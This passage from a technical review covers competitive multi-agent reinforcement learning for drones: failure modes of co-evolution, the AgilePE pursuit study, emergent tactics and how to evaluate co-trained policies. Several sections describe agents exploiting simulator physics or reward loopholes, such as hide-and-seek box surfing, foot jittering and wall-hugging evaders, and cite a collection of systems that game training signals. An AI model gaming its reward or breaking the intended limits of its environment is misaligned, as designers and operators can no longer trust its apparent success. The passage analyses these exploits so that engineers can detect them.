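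**Disengagement** occurs when one side wins so often that the results no longer distinguish good changes from bad ones. If a win scores 1, a loss scores 0 and the chance of winning is $p$, the variance of the score is $p(1-p)$. The variance is 0.25 in an even contest but about 0.01 when one side wins 99 per cent of the time. Almost every outcome then matches the critic's estimate, which leaves PPO little to learn from. Rewarding each step of survival reduces the problem. In Sánchez Roncero and colleagues' game, an evader that always gets caught still earns 1.25 points more for lasting another second.

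A disengaged side can also get worse. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, point out that random changes keep accumulating when the contest no longer selects among them, so a nearly optimal population is likely to degenerate. Their remedy gives the stronger side less credit for beating every opponent than for beating most of them, which leaves the weaker side some victories to learn from. It reduced disengagement in a test problem on strings of ones and zeros, which is very different from drone control.

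**Over-specialisation** means doing well against the opponents met in training and badly against others. It differs from forgetting because the policy may never have had the missing skill. Giving earlier versions the same test can tell the two apart. One of the best chasing robots in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* spun on the spot when a particular fleeing robot moved back and forth. This weakness didn't show in its average results, which were good because it could catch most opponents.

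**Mediocre stability** is a state in which both sides stop improving although better strategies exist. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) credits a 1998 paper by Ficici and Pollack with describing this problem and the collapse of one side. Mediocre stability is easier to reach when rewards are not fully zero-sum. For example, if both drones lose points for jerky commands, both can save points by flying gently, and a drone that manoeuvres slightly harder may lose more points than it gains. The win rate then looks steady, as it would at a good equilibrium.

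An algorithm can fail in more than one of these ways, even on the same problem. In *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, Bader-Natal and Pollack ran the same co-evolutionary algorithm on the same non-transitive number game and obtained disengagement in one example and lock-in, where the populations get stuck, in another. A designer therefore needs several training runs to learn how a method behaves. The score within a run is also a poor guide, because a learner's measured success and even its rank can change sharply when only its opponents have changed (*Governing Strategic Dynamics*, 2025).

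### The collapse reported in AgilePE

In AgilePE, a recent drone experiment by Tang and colleagues, one side appeared to collapse. One pursuer chases one evader in a simulated arena 6 metres long, 6 wide and 3 high. The pursuer earns reward for keeping the evader inside a cone in front of it and for getting closer, and does not have to touch it. Whenever the evader is outside the cone, the reward is calculated as if the evader were at the maximum distance. The evader receives the opposite reward. Both drones lose points for flying too fast, too near the walls or too near each other, and the reward also favours smooth commands.

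Tang and colleagues compared three training methods by the in-view rate, the share of time that the evader spends inside the pursuer's cone. Their latest-opponent training updated both sides at the same time, using 2,048 parallel arenas. The in-view rate swung widely at first, then rose above 0.9 in every run and stayed there. Tang and colleagues interpret this as the collapse of the evader, which had stopped finding ways to escape.

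Tests against scripted opponents give better evidence of what happened. Early in training, the evader got better at escaping a scripted pursuer, and its in-view rate fell from 0.16 after 1,000 training steps to 0.06 after 5,000 and 10,000. By 30,000 steps, the rate had risen to 0.50. The scripted pursuer had not changed, so the evader had forgotten a skill it once had. The learned pursuer did not improve steadily against a scripted evader either. Its in-view rate reached 0.58 and then fell to 0.42.

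The other two methods were fictitious self-play and PFSP, and the published labels for these are unclear. Tang and colleagues describe a rise in the in-view rate from 0.28 to 0.81 as better survival for the evader against a scripted pursuer, but a higher in-view rate is worse for an evader. The figures make sense if that row instead shows learned pursuers chasing a scripted evader, and the other row shows a scripted pursuer chasing learned evaders. This would also explain why both rows start at 0.16, since the first entry in each would be a scripted pursuer against a scripted evader. On this reading, the results are as follows.

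| Training method | Learned pursuer, scripted evader: best in-view rate | Final | Scripted pursuer, learned evader: best in-view rate | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest-opponent | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Fictitious self-play | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| PFSP | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

A high in-view rate is better for the pursuer, and a low one is better for the evader. Fictitious self-play produced a strong pursuer and an evader that kept its skill. PFSP produced the best pursuer, which kept every stored evader in view more than 82 per cent of the time. Its evader did worse against the scripted pursuer, and its in-view rate climbed from 0.07 to 0.58 before falling to 0.30. Tang and colleagues describe the drawback of PFSP as slightly greater vulnerability to simple scripted patterns. If the reading above is right, "slightly" understates the drawback, because the final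 PFSP evader spent six times as long in view as the one from fictitious self-play.

It is hard to establish why PFSP had these effects because the paper describes its sampling in two opposite ways. One passage says that each drone practises mostly against opponents it already handles well, while another says that the chance of meeting an opponent is proportional to the learner's failure rate against it. For the pursuer in the earlier PFSP example, with win rates of 90, 50 and 20 per cent, sampling in proportion to success would give the hardest evader about 13 per cent of the practice, while sampling in proportion to failure would give it 57 per cent. The second rule is closer to normal PFSP and to the paper's explanation of the results, but it is unclear from the text which rule the software used.

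Tang and colleagues also write that PFSP leads to robust policy equilibria, but they report no exploitability figure and no test in which a new opponent trains against a finished policy. Good results against stored opponents can't replace that test, because an equilibrium policy must also withstand opponents outside the pool.

The evaders learned recognisable tactics. One evader from latest-opponent training, facing a scripted pursuer that flew straight at it, dashed behind the pursuer and slowed down until the pursuer began to turn. The evader then circled, and the pursuer could not turn quickly enough to catch it in the cone. Tang and colleagues call this tactic "dash-and-flank". It may be part of what the evader later forgot, but they do not say when in training they recorded it. Against an evader that spun rapidly, the learned pursuer kept its distance and made small corrections to its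 aim.

The team then flew the policies on real quadrotors without further training. Each drone ran its policy on its own computer, and a motion-capture system supplied the positions. In one flight, the evader dashed towards a side wall, reversed and got behind the pursuer. In another, it escaped from view by darting left and right. Tang and colleagues don't report the number of flights or a success rate, so the flights show only that the tactics can work in a laboratory. The paper's summary also mentions "cooperative flanking", although every experiment had just one pursuer and one evader.

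### When an imbalance is not a failure

The equilibrium of a zero-sum game can heavily favour one side, as in a race between a fast drone and a slow one, and more training would not make such a contest even. An in-view rate above 0.9 therefore does not by itself prove that the evader's training failed.

AgilePE's rules may well favour the pursuer. If an evader circles a pursuer at speed $v$ and distance $d$, the pursuer has to turn at $v/d$ radians per second to keep facing it. At 3 metres per second, that is 1.5 radians (about 86 degrees) per second at a distance of 2 metres, and four times as fast at half a metre. A pursuer that keeps its distance can therefore keep the evader in view by turning fairly slowly, while the evader has to fly a long way round. The penalty for getting too close gives the pursuer another reason to stay back.

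The PFSP results also fit this explanation. The final PFSP pursuer kept all the stored evaders in view more than 82 per cent of the time, even though the evaders had trained against a range of opponents. Tang and colleagues interpret that rate as a sign of robust pursuit, but interpret a rate above 90 per cent under latest-opponent training as a sign of collapse. The two rates are too similar to show, on their own, whether the pursuer is strong or the evader has collapsed.

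However, the rules cannot explain everything, because they stayed the same throughout the tests against the scripted pursuer, in which the evader's in-view rate rose from 0.06 to 0.50. The evidence for forgetting is therefore stronger than the evidence that the evader could have done much better against the final learned pursuer. The rules could have given the pursuer an advantage that training then increased.

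Some researchers adjust the rules to keep both sides learning. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* limited the chasing robots' wheels to 8.5 radians per second and the fleeing robots' wheels to 10, so that neither side would reach the maximum or minimum score. This protects against disengagement but changes the problem. An interceptor trained against artificially slow intruders would need more training, and new tests, at the speeds it will actually face.

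The most informative experiment for AgilePE would be to freeze the final pursuer and train several new evaders against it from scratch. If any of them brought the in-view rate far below 0.9, that would show that the old evader failed because of its training. If none did, the rules might favour the pursuer, or reinforcement learning might again have missed a good escape. Giving the evaders a higher top speed would help to separate these explanations. If they still could not escape when the rules clearly favoured them, that would suggest a problem with the training.

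## What unexpected strategies have emerged?

Researchers call a behaviour emergent when it appears in training although nobody programmed it. It may be a useful tactic, such as flying a wide line to keep a rival from passing. It may also be an exploit of the simulator or the reward, which scores points without doing what the designer wanted, or an exploit of one opponent's habits, which stops working against anyone else. All three can look clever on video, but an engineer building a real drone can rely only on the useful tactic.

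### How to tell them apart

An engineer can change the simulator, the reward or the opponent, one at a time, and check whether the behaviour still works.

| Behaviour | Changed simulator | Changed reward | Changed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful tactic | Works | Works, if the goal is the same | Works against most |
| Exploit of the simulator | Fails | Usually works | Usually works |
| Exploit of the reward | Usually works | Fails | Usually works |
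| Exploit of one opponent's habits | Usually works | Usually works | Fails |

*The Open Ant* (2026) describes a policy for a legged research robot that earned high rewards in simulation by rapidly jittering the robot's feet. The policy exploited errors in the simulated movement and ground contact that would not occur on a real robot. The robot trained alone, so exploits of this kind don't require an opponent.

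An engineer can run the reward test in two ways. The first is to score the finished policy by what the designer wanted, such as intruders caught, instead of by points earned. This shows whether the behaviour is useful. The second is to train again with a different reward, which shows whether the old reward caused the behaviour.

The opponent test is a form of cross-play, which means testing agents with opponents or teammates from other training runs or methods. The "dash-and-flank" strategy that Tang and colleagues recorded needs this test because it worked against a scripted pursuer that turned too slowly.

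None of these tests is conclusive on its own. A good tactic can fail against an opponent that has learned to counter it, and a drone gains nothing by blocking a rival if its reward no longer depends on winning.

### Racing to win

Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained 32-gram drones to race each other through gates. Their reward is sparse, meaning that most of the points come from a few events:

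| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Passing a gate in the lead | +10 |
| Passing a gate behind the rival | +5 |
| Completing a lap first | +50 |
| A crash that ends the drone's race | −2 |
| Contact, for each time step | −0.1 |

The drone also loses points for commanding fast rotations. The reward has no term for speed, overtaking or blocking. Most earlier racing systems use a dense reward, which the drone receives at every step for getting closer to the next gate. This reward is $d_{t-1} - d_t$, where $d_t$ is the distance to the gate at step $t$.

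The team compared four training set-ups, with drones trained alone or in pairs and given either the dense or the sparse reward. In pairs, drones with the dense reward also earned reward for gaining on their rival. Both drones in a pair learned at the same time, each with its own policy and critic, and the team kept the one that had earned more reward.

The team used two tracks, a figure-eight with five gates and a more complex track with six. Each also had a version with obstacles, which forced a drone to fly away from the next gate before reaching it. The team first tested the policies that had trained alone, giving each 50 simulated three-lap runs per track.

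| Track | Dense: runs completed | Dense: collisions | Sparse: runs completed | Sparse: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Figure-eight with obstacles | 0% | 175 | 98% | 12 |
| Complex | 98% | 1 | 94% | 16 |
| Complex with obstacles | 0% | 0 | 0% | 69 |

The dense reward produced faster laps without obstacles (4.76 seconds on the figure-eight, against 5.29), but when there were obstacles it penalized the detour the drone needed to make. That drone had no collisions on the hardest track, but this isn't a sign of safety because it never completed a lap there. All the collisions in the other results were with gates or obstacles, so they don't show how the drones behave near a rival.

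The policy trained in pairs with the sparse reward did best in simulated races between two drones, winning an average of 91 per cent of its races across all tracks and opponents. Against the policy trained alone with the dense reward, it won all 50 races on the figure-eight track and 42 of 50 on the complex track without obstacles.

It had not trained against any of these opponents, and on the figure-eight without obstacles it won only 62 per cent of races against the sparse policy that had trained alone and 66 per cent against the dense policy that had trained in pairs. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute these low win rates to opponents running into it or flying erratically.

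The drones also learned to slow down once their opponent had crashed. On the complex track, the winning policy averaged 5.9 metres per second against an active opponent and 5.3 after the opponent crashed. It passed the final gate at 8.3 metres per second in the first case and 5.4 in the second. This fits the reward, since a drone with no rival left gets the points for leading even if it flies cautiously.

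In one real race, the leading drone blocked its rival by flying wide as it entered a gate, forcing the rival outside and into the gate frame. In a comparison flight with the opponent already out of the race, the leading drone took a safer path. This one example suggests that blocking can work outside the simulator. It doesn't show whether blocking works against drones trained differently, because both drones came from the same training method.

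In flight on the figure-eight, the policy's average speed differed from its simulated speed by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the dense policy that had trained alone. It also crashed less, and it was the only one to complete the figure-eight with obstacles.

The races against unfamiliar opponents went less well for the sparse policy. On the figure-eight, the dense policy that had trained in pairs flew badly and lost to the other opponents, but all three of its races against the sparse policy were draws because both drones crashed. The sparse policy was clearly ahead in two of them, and in the third both drones rushed into the central gate at the start. On the complex track, the sparse policy won two of three races against the dense policy that had trained alone, and the third ended in a collision. There were only a few races, but they show that a weak opponent can be more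 dangerous than a strong one if it flies unpredictably.

### What a collision costs

A drone earns 5 points more for passing a gate in the lead than for passing it behind, and loses only 0.1 points for each time step of contact. Leaving aside the risk of a crash, one time step of contact therefore increases the drone's expected reward if it raises its chance of leading at the next gate by more than 2 percentage points. The simulated drones make 50 decisions a second, so a full second of contact cancels the 5 points gained by leading at one gate.

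The risk of a crash is a stronger deterrent, mainly because a crashed drone can't earn any more points. But this deters the leader more than the drone behind, which has fewer points to lose. In a figure-eight lap, which has six gate passes because the drones cross one gate twice, the leader can earn 110 points, including the bonus, and the drone behind can earn 30.

Suppose that the trailing drone considers a risky move with one lap left. If only the rival crashes, the trailing drone's reward rises from 30 to 110, a gain of 80. If it crashes itself, it loses 32, counting the crash penalty. With probabilities $a$ and $b$ for these two outcomes, the move pays when

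$$80a > 32b$$

The trailing drone can therefore gain expected reward from the move even if it is twice as likely to crash itself as to knock out only its rival. This calculation leaves out discounting and the smaller penalties, and Pasumarti and colleagues do not report deliberate ramming. The reward does not penalize damage to the other drone, which may be acceptable for 32-gram racers in an empty hall but not for an aircraft near people.

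A larger penalty for flying close to other drones can change how drones behave. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) uses an adjustable penalty of this kind in races with up to four drones. Its main method trains a policy against past versions of itself and a fixed set of policies from other methods. The drones learned to block, to yield when overtaking was unsafe, and to allow for the downward air flow from other drones.

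The team ran 64,000 simulated four-drone races to compare training methods. Policies trained alone had the fastest laps, averaging 4.93 seconds, and the most first places, but they failed to finish most of their races. The main method averaged 4.96 seconds, had the highest completion rate, and halved the collisions. A contest that counts only first places could therefore favour the more dangerous policies.

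Geles and colleagues also found behaviour that worked only with familiar opponents. Four drones that learned together avoided each other almost perfectly by settling on different racing lines. When each policy raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60 per cent of the race on average.

In real races between four drones using the main method, average completion was 91 per cent. When three of these drones raced against a Swiss champion pilot, they averaged 92 per cent and the pilot averaged 58 per cent. All the drones flew in a motion-capture room, and the four-drone results come from only seven races, but they are still stronger evidence about crowded airspace than Pasumarti and colleagues' duels.

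### Walls and crashes

Gavin and Bronz (2026) simulate a pursuit game between three pursuers with nets and one equally agile evader in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The evader quickly learned to fly close to the arena walls because the pursuers avoided them. Gavin and Bronz had to deal with this loophole, which they also report in earlier one-against-one work with Lacroix, *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

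The tactic worked because of how the pursuers were rewarded. A pursuer loses 30 points for leaving the arena and earns 10 for a capture. If these were the only rewards, it should attempt a capture near a wall only if its chance of success is more than three times its chance of leaving the arena.

Gavin and Bronz added a buffer zone along the walls and penalized only the evader for entering it. This confined the evader to a central space of 12 by 12 by 6 metres, about 5 per cent of the volume of the 32 by 32 by 16 metre arena. The pursuers could use the whole arena.

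The pursuers in turn learned to exploit the patch. They split up, pushed the evader towards the edge of its space, and intercepted it where it turned back. This tactic depends on a penalty that no real intruder would face. An intruder could cross the edge and fly away, so the tactic would probably fail the reward test.

The final pursuers caught the evader trained with PFSP in 88 per cent of 10,000 simulated episodes, but it is unclear how many captures depended on the boundary. Gavin and Bronz acknowledge that the restricted space is a strong assumption and suggest it may also explain why the pursuers rarely surrounded the evader.

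The other loophole is that a drone that earned points whenever its opponent crashed might learn to cause crashes instead of chasing or escaping. As a precaution, Gavin and Bronz gave neither side a reward when the other hit the ground or left the arena. They do not report that drones had learned to force crashes before this rule.

The rule removes the direct reward for a crash but may leave an indirect one. An evader about to lose 10 points for being caught avoids that loss if a pursuer crashes first, because the crash ends the episode. When an opponent leaves the arena, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues' algorithm also ends the episode, but it adds the critic's estimate of what the remaining drone would have gone on to earn. That estimate should be low for an evader about to be caught, so the evader gains little from the pursuer's exit. It is unclear from Gavin and Bronz's description whether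 their algorithm does the same.

The method also counts an opponent's crash as a complete success when deciding whether a policy is good enough to join the pool of stored opponents. A policy that makes opponents crash could therefore enter the pool sooner, even though it earns no reward for the crashes.

Pursuers crashed much more often against better evaders. Those trained only against a scripted evader crashed in 12 per cent of episodes against it, but in 84 per cent against the evader trained with PFSP, which crashed in well under 1 per cent. These figures do not prove that the evader had learned to lure pursuers into crashes, because the pursuers may have been unprepared for such an agile target.

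### Hide-and-seek

The best-known example of learned strategies and counter-strategies comes from simulated hide-and-seek rather than drones. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an area with walls, boxes and ramps. Agents could move objects and lock them in place. At each time step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers got the opposite score. For the first 40 per cent of each episode, the seekers could not move and nobody scored.

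| Total episodes | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start of training | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get into the forts |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps away and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers ride on boxes to reach the forts |
| 458 million | Hiders lock the boxes before building |

The figure for the last stage comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others come from Baker and colleagues. A seeker rode a box, which the team called box surfing, by climbing a locked ramp, stepping onto the box and holding on to it. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, so the box moved with the seeker on top. A real person cannot move a box they are standing on by pulling on it, so box surfing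 exploited the simulator, though it was also a good tactic within the game.

Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists other exploits from the same project. Some hiders used faulty contact physics to remove the ramps from the play area. Some seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, when there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders took a box and kept running. The main version of the game deducts 10 points from agents that go too far outside the area.

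Baker and colleagues also varied the game, which allows a check similar to the simulator and reward tests. In a simpler layout where agents could not lock ramps, the hiders pulled the ramp into their room before blocking the doors. This served the same purpose as locking the ramp, so the defence did not depend on the locking rule. But when the team removed the walls and varied less of the layout, most of the later strategies never appeared.

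In another version, hiders had to protect food from seekers. The team expected them to build a large fort around the food, but the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers were frozen and trapped them there with boxes. This version penalized hiders for going near the walls once the seekers could move. The tactic appeared in half the training time when the team removed that penalty, and in twice the time when they applied it throughout the episode. Because the tactic appeared in both cases, the penalty had not caused it. The more likely cause was the rule that let hiders move while the seekers were frozen, which the team kept in all three versions.

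More recent examples come from many areas of machine learning. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour, 16 of them new and told by the researchers involved. They distinguish systems that game the training signal from systems that break the intended limits of their environment, which is similar to the distinction between reward and simulator exploits. They conclude that such behaviour is common, but the collection can't show how often it happens because the cases were chosen for being surprising.

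### Why opponents find flaws

A learning algorithm has no information about which strategies the designer would approve of. It only compares rewards. Let $\Pi_{\text{ok}}$ be the policies that the designer would accept and $\Pi_{\text{bad}}$ the others that the simulator allows. Against opponents with policies $\pi_{-i}$, agent $i$ can earn more by exploiting a flaw when

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{bad}}} U_i(\pi, \pi_{-i}) \;>\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{ok}}} U_i(\pi, \pi_{-i})$$

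How much agents gain from exploiting a flaw, compared with using acceptable strategies, depends on their opponents' policies, so a flaw can become worth exploiting without any change to the rules. Box surfing was possible from the first episode of hide-and-seek, but the seekers had little to gain from it while they could drag a ramp to a fort. Once the hiders locked the ramps away, the acceptable ways of getting in stopped working and box surfing became worthwhile.

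An agent that trains alone may stop searching once it finds a strategy that earns a high reward. In an arms race, the opponent's progress lowers that reward, so the agent keeps searching. Co-evolution therefore works as a search for flaws in the rules, though not a thorough one. After the hiders learned to lock the ramps, the seekers needed about 270 million more episodes to discover box surfing, so a training run that finds no exploit may just have been too short.

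Patching a flaw lowers the reward for one bad policy, so the next-best policy takes its place, and that one may be bad too. A patch also adds a rule that the other side can learn to use, as Gavin and Bronz's pursuers did with the buffer zone. Designers therefore need to retrain both sides and repeat the tests after each patch.

### Unexpected by whom?

One objection to this subject is that "unexpected" describes the designer's foresight rather than the agent. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment supports this objection. According to Quanta Magazine, the programmers had predicted chasing, hiding and forts, and the first four stages did not surprise them, but box surfing did. Yet the same algorithm and reward produced all six stages, and the agents did not treat box surfing as a different kind of strategy. OpenAI wrote that the agents used some strategies that "we did not know our environment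 supported", which describes what the designers knew. Someone who had thought carefully about the movement rule could have predicted box surfing.

Results also become less surprising as people see similar ones. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist who was sceptical of the experiment's usefulness, asked Quanta Magazine whether such results should still surprise anyone after Dota and StarCraft. A designer who has read about box surfing will probably check for something similar, but a newcomer may not. The three tests are more useful than the label because their results do not depend on the observer.

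The designer's foresight still matters for safety, because engineers mostly write rules and tests for the failures they can imagine. Gavin and Bronz anticipated forced crashes and wrote a rule against rewarding them, but they dealt with the wall-hugging only after their evaders had learned it. Discovering a failure this way takes some computing time in a simulator, but with real drones it could destroy an aircraft or injure someone.

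## How can a co-trained swarm be evaluated?

When both sides learn, the score between them is a poor measure of progress. Suppose a team of pursuers catches its evader in half of the episodes after one day of training and in half after ten days. Both sides may have improved at the same pace, neither may have changed, or both may have got worse. An engineer can tell these cases apart by flying pursuers from one day against evaders from another. The capture rates below are invented to show the pattern to look for.

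| Pursuers and evader | Progress | Stagnation | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 pursuers, day 1 evader | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Day 10 pursuers, day 10 evader | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Day 10 pursuers, day 1 evader | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Day 1 pursuers, day 10 evader | 10% | 50% | 90% |

In Gavin and Bronz's three-against-one simulations, pursuers trained against the latest opponent caught an evader trained the same way in 50.9 per cent of episodes. Pursuers trained with prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP) caught the same evader in 93.3 per cent, so the earlier near-even score did not show that the evader was hard to catch.

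### Where Elo ratings fail

Elo gives each policy $i$ one number, $r_i$, and predicts the chance that $i$ beats $j$ from the difference between their ratings:

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

Under this formula, a 70 per cent win rate corresponds to a lead of 147 points. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70 per cent of the time, then A should be 147 points above B, B 147 above C, and C 147 above A. No set of ratings can satisfy this, because A would have to be rated above itself. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for competitive Pokémon, computes Elo by converting each win rate into a rating difference and finding the ratings that fit best overall. For this cycle, the best fit gives all three policies the same rating, so Elo predicts a 50 per cent win rate for every pairing, which is wrong by 20 percentage points.

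Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give an exact test for this problem. Elo can reproduce a set of win rates only if, for every three policies,

$$\ln\frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}} + \ln\frac{p_{BC}}{p_{CB}} + \ln\frac{p_{CA}}{p_{AC}} = 0$$

In the example the sum is 2.54. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same failure with three real programs that play the board game Go, two variants of AlphaGo and a program called Zen. The first variant beat the second in 70 per cent of games, the second beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first in 60 per cent. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An extended version of Elo, which gives each program extra numbers to represent cycles, predicted the right favourite in all three.

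Copies of an opponent also distort Elo. If an engineer adds an exact copy of C to the pool and every pair plays equally often, B usually beats both copies and A usually loses to both. B's rating rises to 35 points above the average and A's falls to 35 below, although no policy has changed. Elo then predicts that B will win 60 per cent of its matches against A, but B still loses 70 per cent of them.

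Training pools are full of near-copies because each saved version develops from the one before. This is another reason to be cautious about the Elo ratings that Hansen and colleagues gave to 100 saved attackers and 100 saved defenders.

### Keeping the whole table

A cross-play payoff matrix avoids squeezing the results into one number per policy. Each row is a pursuer policy, each column is an evader policy, and each cell holds the average result of $N$ episodes between them:

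$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} u_k(\pi_i, \pi_j)$$

Here $u_k$ is 1 if the pursuers catch the evader in episode $k$ and 0 otherwise. Cycles remain visible in the matrix, and a copied policy only repeats a row or column. The standard error of a cell is $\sqrt{M_{ij}(1-M_{ij})/N}$, which is at most 0.5 percentage points with $N = 10{,}000$ episodes and at most about 11 points with $N = 20$.

If the rows and columns hold successive versions from one training run, the matrix tests each side against all past versions of the other. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues did this for 13 generations of their quadrotors. Under PFSP, later pursuers could generally still catch earlier evaders. This pattern was weaker under latest-opponent training, which is consistent with forgetting and cycling. The published matrices average three training runs, so they could hide cycles that occurred at different times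 in different runs.

A policy can also beat every opponent its predecessors faced and still have a weakness that none of those opponents exploited, since they all learned in the same run. The matrix therefore needs opponents from outside that run. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) used a laser-tag game to match every training run of one method against every run of another, with 100 pairings for each pair of methods, on 13 levels that the agents had not trained on. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), which tested game strategies developed with language models, kept five opponents out of training and compared results against them with results against five familiar ones. It also played the best strategies against each other, and one beat another despite scoring lower on the fixed benchmark. The same kind of matrix can test teammates that have never trained together, as in *Training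 Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026).

Laboratories could compare their drones more easily if they shared a set of frozen opponents. *MINDGAMES* (2026) provides such a set for language-model agents that play strategy games. It uses strong opponents that rarely cause errors, so that a new agent cannot rise in the rankings mainly because its opponents forfeit. A drone version would likewise need evaders that rarely crash by themselves.

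Fixed tests become less useful over time. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, methods could overfit to the fixed maps of a popular StarCraft benchmark, and the benchmark's successor generates scenarios automatically. A drone benchmark could also vary starting positions and speeds automatically, and keep some opponents secret.

### Interceptions and crashes

Gavin and Bronz published one of the most informative matrices for drones. They tested seven kinds of pursuer team against five kinds of evader, running 10,000 simulated episodes of up to ten seconds for each pairing. The table below gives some of their results as percentages. The scripted evader follows a potential-field rule, and the scripted pursuers use a similar rule to chase. Leaving the arena counts as a crash.

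| Pursuers | Evader | Caught | Escaped | Only pursuers crashed | Only evader crashed | Both crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against a scripted evader | Scripted | 65.2 | 5.7 | 11.9 | 15.1 | 2.1 |
| Trained against a scripted evader | PFSP | 3.5 | 11.9 | 84.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Latest-opponent | Scripted | 69.3 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 10.6 | 2.0 |
| Latest-opponent | PFSP | 22.5 | 45.0 | 32.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
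| PFSP | Scripted | 88.1 | 0.2 | 4.1 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| PFSP | PFSP | 88.4 | 3.4 | 7.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| PFSP, velocity commands | PFSP | 17.7 | 77.6 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Scripted | PFSP | 0.5 | 96.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

The pursuers trained against a scripted evader looked competent when tested against that evader. Against the PFSP evader, they almost never made a catch and crashed in more than five out of six episodes. The PFSP pursuers caught each evader about 88 per cent of the time.

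A catch rate alone does not show how the other episodes ended. The scripted pursuers and those trained against a scripted evader both caught the PFSP evader in less than 4 per cent of episodes, but the scripted pursuers nearly always stayed in the air while the trained ones nearly always crashed. Latest-opponent pursuers had a slightly higher catch rate than the PFSP pursuers that steered by velocity commands (22.5 per cent against 17.7), but crashed seven times as often. An operator protecting a stadium might well choose the PFSP pursuers because they crash less.

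A crash by the evader is just as hard to score. Counting it as a success for the pursuers raises the success rate of the team trained against a scripted evader from 65.2 to 80.3 per cent when it faces that same evader. Counting crashes this way may be reasonable over an empty field, but it is not over a crowd.

The crash columns combine different events, such as hitting the ground and leaving the arena, and omit some contacts. When a pursuer's body touches the evader, the drones lose a few points and the episode continues, so a team could bump into its target repeatedly without recording a crash. A safety test should count these contacts separately and record their speed.

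The average time to catch can also mislead if it includes only successful episodes, because weak pursuers can seem fast when they catch only easy targets. Gavin and Bronz therefore entered ten seconds for every episode without a catch. On this measure, the PFSP pursuers averaged 3.71 seconds against the PFSP evader, and those trained against a scripted evader averaged 9.99 seconds. The measure still treats a crash after one second the same as a safe ten-second chase without a catch.

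With 10,000 episodes, the 88.4 per cent catch rate is accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points for those policies. Retraining might change it by more, and the published table does not show how much results vary between training runs. Every result comes from simulation and from the restricted central space described earlier.

In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) audited 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating AI agents. None reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs alongside the main scores. They propose publishing the records of individual runs so that others can apply their own scoring rules. For drones, such records would let readers decide whether an evader's crash should count as a win for the pursuers.

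### Ranking policies without Elo

A large matrix is hard to read, and a designer may still need to choose one policy. Nash averaging, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, ranks policies by how they do against an equilibrium mixture of opponents. It starts from the log-odds of each win rate:

$$A_{ij} = \ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}, \qquad p^* \in \arg\max_p \min_q\; p^{\mathsf T} A q, \qquad n = A p^*$$

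The vector $p^*$ gives each policy a weight, and $n$ contains the ratings. If several equilibria exist, the method uses the one that spreads the weight most evenly. In the A, B and C cycle, each policy gets a weight of one third and a rating of zero. After an engineer adds a copy of C, C and its copy share C's weight of one third, and all the ratings stay at zero. The ranking no longer depends on how many near-copies are in the pool.

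*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) used the method to choose test opponents for simulated football. The method gave weight to three of ten existing teams, which had different styles and non-transitive results. Team A won or drew 59.7 per cent of its games against team B, and team B won or drew 71.1 per cent against team C.

Nash averaging applies only to two-player zero-sum games, although each player can be a whole team. A small change in the results can also change a rating greatly. In one example from Balduzzi and colleagues, three policies are tied at zero until a tiny change in the win rates drops one to −1.5, equivalent to an 18 per cent win rate. Small samples are also a problem, because five wins in five flights give infinite log-odds.

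The method also ignores which opponents an operator expects to meet. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that it may judge agents on only a few tasks and has no way to mark some tasks as more important. If most intruders near an airport hover to take photographs, a pursuer's record against hovering drones matters a great deal, but the equilibrium may give those drones no weight because they are easy to catch.

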